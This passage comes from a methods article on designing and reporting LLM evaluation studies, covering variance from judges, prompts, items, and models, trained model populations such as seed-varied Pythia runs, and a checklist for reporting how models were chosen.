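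Anand recommends adding judges before adding items, and stating which judges a reliability figure covers. Changing the scoring method can help even more. When judges used MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers instead of a generic scale, the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. When judges chose the better of two answers, one judge was enough, although the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often.

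The 42 systems were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Treating them as 42 independent systems probably makes the estimate of $\sigma_s^2$ look more precise than it is. The same problem applies to the judges, because the six current ones came from only two model families.

#### Items and prompts sampled, with models fixed

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, sampled items and prompt wordings but treated models as fixed, on the grounds that researchers usually choose judges deliberately and do not seek to generalise to a population of models. In one application, which used the AILuminate safety benchmark, three judges assessed 141 responses from four models. MLCommons, which produces AILuminate, funded Messing's salary for the work.

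The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreement between judges over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Moving from one judge and one wording to three of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Keeping the three judges but using five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

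The priorities were different on MMLU, where an answer key replaces the judges. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for 2.7%, so in the decision study it was best to add questions first, and to add wordings only when the questions ran out. Asking each question three times instead gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error. Messing recommends a small pilot in the setting of interest because the shares of variance differ so much between applications.

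#### Models sampled

Neither study estimates how a treatment effect varies across a population of models. Hardy and Kim (2026) come closer in *Knowledge without Wisdom* by treating models as a sampled facet. They had 16 models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons under three prompting strategies, then measured how far the ratings were from the pupils' learning gains.

General differences between models accounted for about 7% of the variance in squared error (95% interval 2% to 18%). The three-way interaction of model, rating task and transcript accounted for about 19%. When errors were averaged over all 16 models and three strategies, the relative differences between combinations of task and transcript had a reliability of 0.66. Hardy and Kim conclude that modest numbers of models and prompts are enough to recover the error that models share. But their formula treats the 16 models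 as independent, so it would overstate the reliability for new families if related models make similar errors.

#### Why another study's numbers may not transfer

In a study of how often to repeat a question about brands, Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, first published fixed numbers of runs and then withdrew them, because they rested on synthetic data. The corrected analysis gives a rule instead. If $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance between questions and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance between runs, a reliability of 0.8 requires

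$$n = \frac{4\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_c^2}$$

runs. Five runs gave a reliability of 0.96 across 250 different questions, but only 0.27 across five versions of one question (95% interval 0 to 0.52). Very different questions are easy to tell apart even with noisy measurements. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product using this protocol, but the rule itself follows from the definition of reliability.

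A pilot with several model families would give rough estimates of τ, ρ and the prompt variance. A pilot with only two or three models can estimate the prompt variance well but gives almost no information about τ.

### Released models or models trained for the study

A broad panel of released models can cover the models people use, but those models differ in many ways at once, and their developers often don't disclose which earlier models they derive from. Researchers can instead train their own population of models and vary only the training data or the random seed, a number that controls random parts of training such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

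Runs with different seeds are independent draws from one training procedure. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) accordingly treats an architecture and its training method as defining a distribution over weights. It used models from *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 pretraining runs to EleutherAI's Pythia models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. *PolyPythias* found training largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Researchers still need to check that the runs differ, given the mistake that Tang and colleagues found in this collection.

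In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built a larger population to study refusals of harmful requests. They started with 25 pretraining data recipes, each a choice of sources and filters. For each recipe, they took three base models from a public collection, with a billion parameters each, that differed only in seed. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

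| Source of variation in a model's overall refusal rate | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Order of examples in safety training | 19% | 11% to 37% |

About half of the variance therefore came from chance in training. A researcher who compared one model per recipe could easily mistake a lucky run for a better recipe.

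These shares also give an effective number of models. If the 25 recipes were independent draws from a population of recipes, the average refusal rate of the 150 models would be as precise as that of

$$\frac{1}{0.49/25 + 0.32/75 + 0.19/150} \approx 40$$

independent models. Training one model on each of 40 recipes would give about the same precision for that average, but it could not separate the effect of the recipe from chance. Refusal rate is also a trait, so these shares do not show how a treatment effect would vary.

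Deliberately varying the training data allows causal conclusions that a panel of released models cannot support. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models on different mixtures that made up 1% to 2% of the data in a late stage of pretraining. Mixtures built around stories of well-behaved AI did much worse than a mixture of synthetic documents describing how an AI system should behave. The experiment shows that the choice of mixture mattered, but it can't identify which feature was responsible because the mixtures differed in more than one way.

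The main weakness of a trained population is that it is narrow. Chang and colleagues' 150 models all share one architecture, size and post-training method. König and colleagues say that small controlled experiments usually have this limitation. They cite work in which small models stopped being a valid guide to choosing training data once other training settings changed. They also warn against using fine-tuning as a substitute for pretraining to save compute. Fine-tuning experiments tend to overstate how much private data a model leaks, because the model is trained on each example several times.

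Cost is another obstacle. *Pythia* (2023) estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million in computing, and trained one copy of each original Pythia model instead. When models are this expensive, the best design uses many more prompts per model. If a model cost as much as 100,000 prompts, the best design in the invented example would use about 1,860 prompts per model instead of 42.

A broad panel is better for testing whether "check your answer" helps language models on average. A trained population is better for testing whether something in the training data causes the gain. If results from the trained population suggest a cause, the researcher can check whether released models with that kind of training gain more, as long as their developers disclose how they were trained.

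### What a report should state

Readers can judge how far a result generalizes only if they know how the researchers chose the models. The table lists the information they need, with example entries from an invented study.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target population | Instruction-following models on sale in March 2026 |
| Sampling frame | One service's catalogue of 100 models on 1 March |
| Selection rule | One model drawn at random from each of 22 families |
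| Exclusions | Two models withdrawn from the catalogue before testing |
| Versions | Exact version, settings, scaffold and test dates for each model |
| Lineage | Known base models and teachers, with "undisclosed" where unknown |
| Per-model effects | Effect, standard error and number of prompts for each of the 20 models |

A study should also word its conclusion to cover only the target population. Lin points out that claims about language models can extend across prompts, tasks, model families and versions, and that each extension needs its own evidence. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a study of eight languages, commits to drawing conclusions only about the registered models, tasks and languages.

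For hosted models, the same plan includes recording the date, the advertised version and a digital fingerprint of each response. These records can also reveal faults in the experiment. In Anand's study, the service that relayed requests to the models at first returned stored copies of earlier answers for 99.8% of the repeated measurements, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand discovered this from the response identifiers. Some judges also returned empty answers, which removed them from the panel without any visible error. A list of exclusions should therefore include models that failed during testing.

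In Anand's audit of papers that used model judges to compare systems, only 38.8% gave the judge's exact version and about 20% said whether they had repeated the evaluation.

Per-model effects are especially useful to later researchers. If two of the tested models turn out to have had the same teacher, anyone with the 20 effects and their standard errors can regroup the models and recalculate the interval. Results from many such studies would also show how large τ usually is, which researchers need to know to decide how many models to test.
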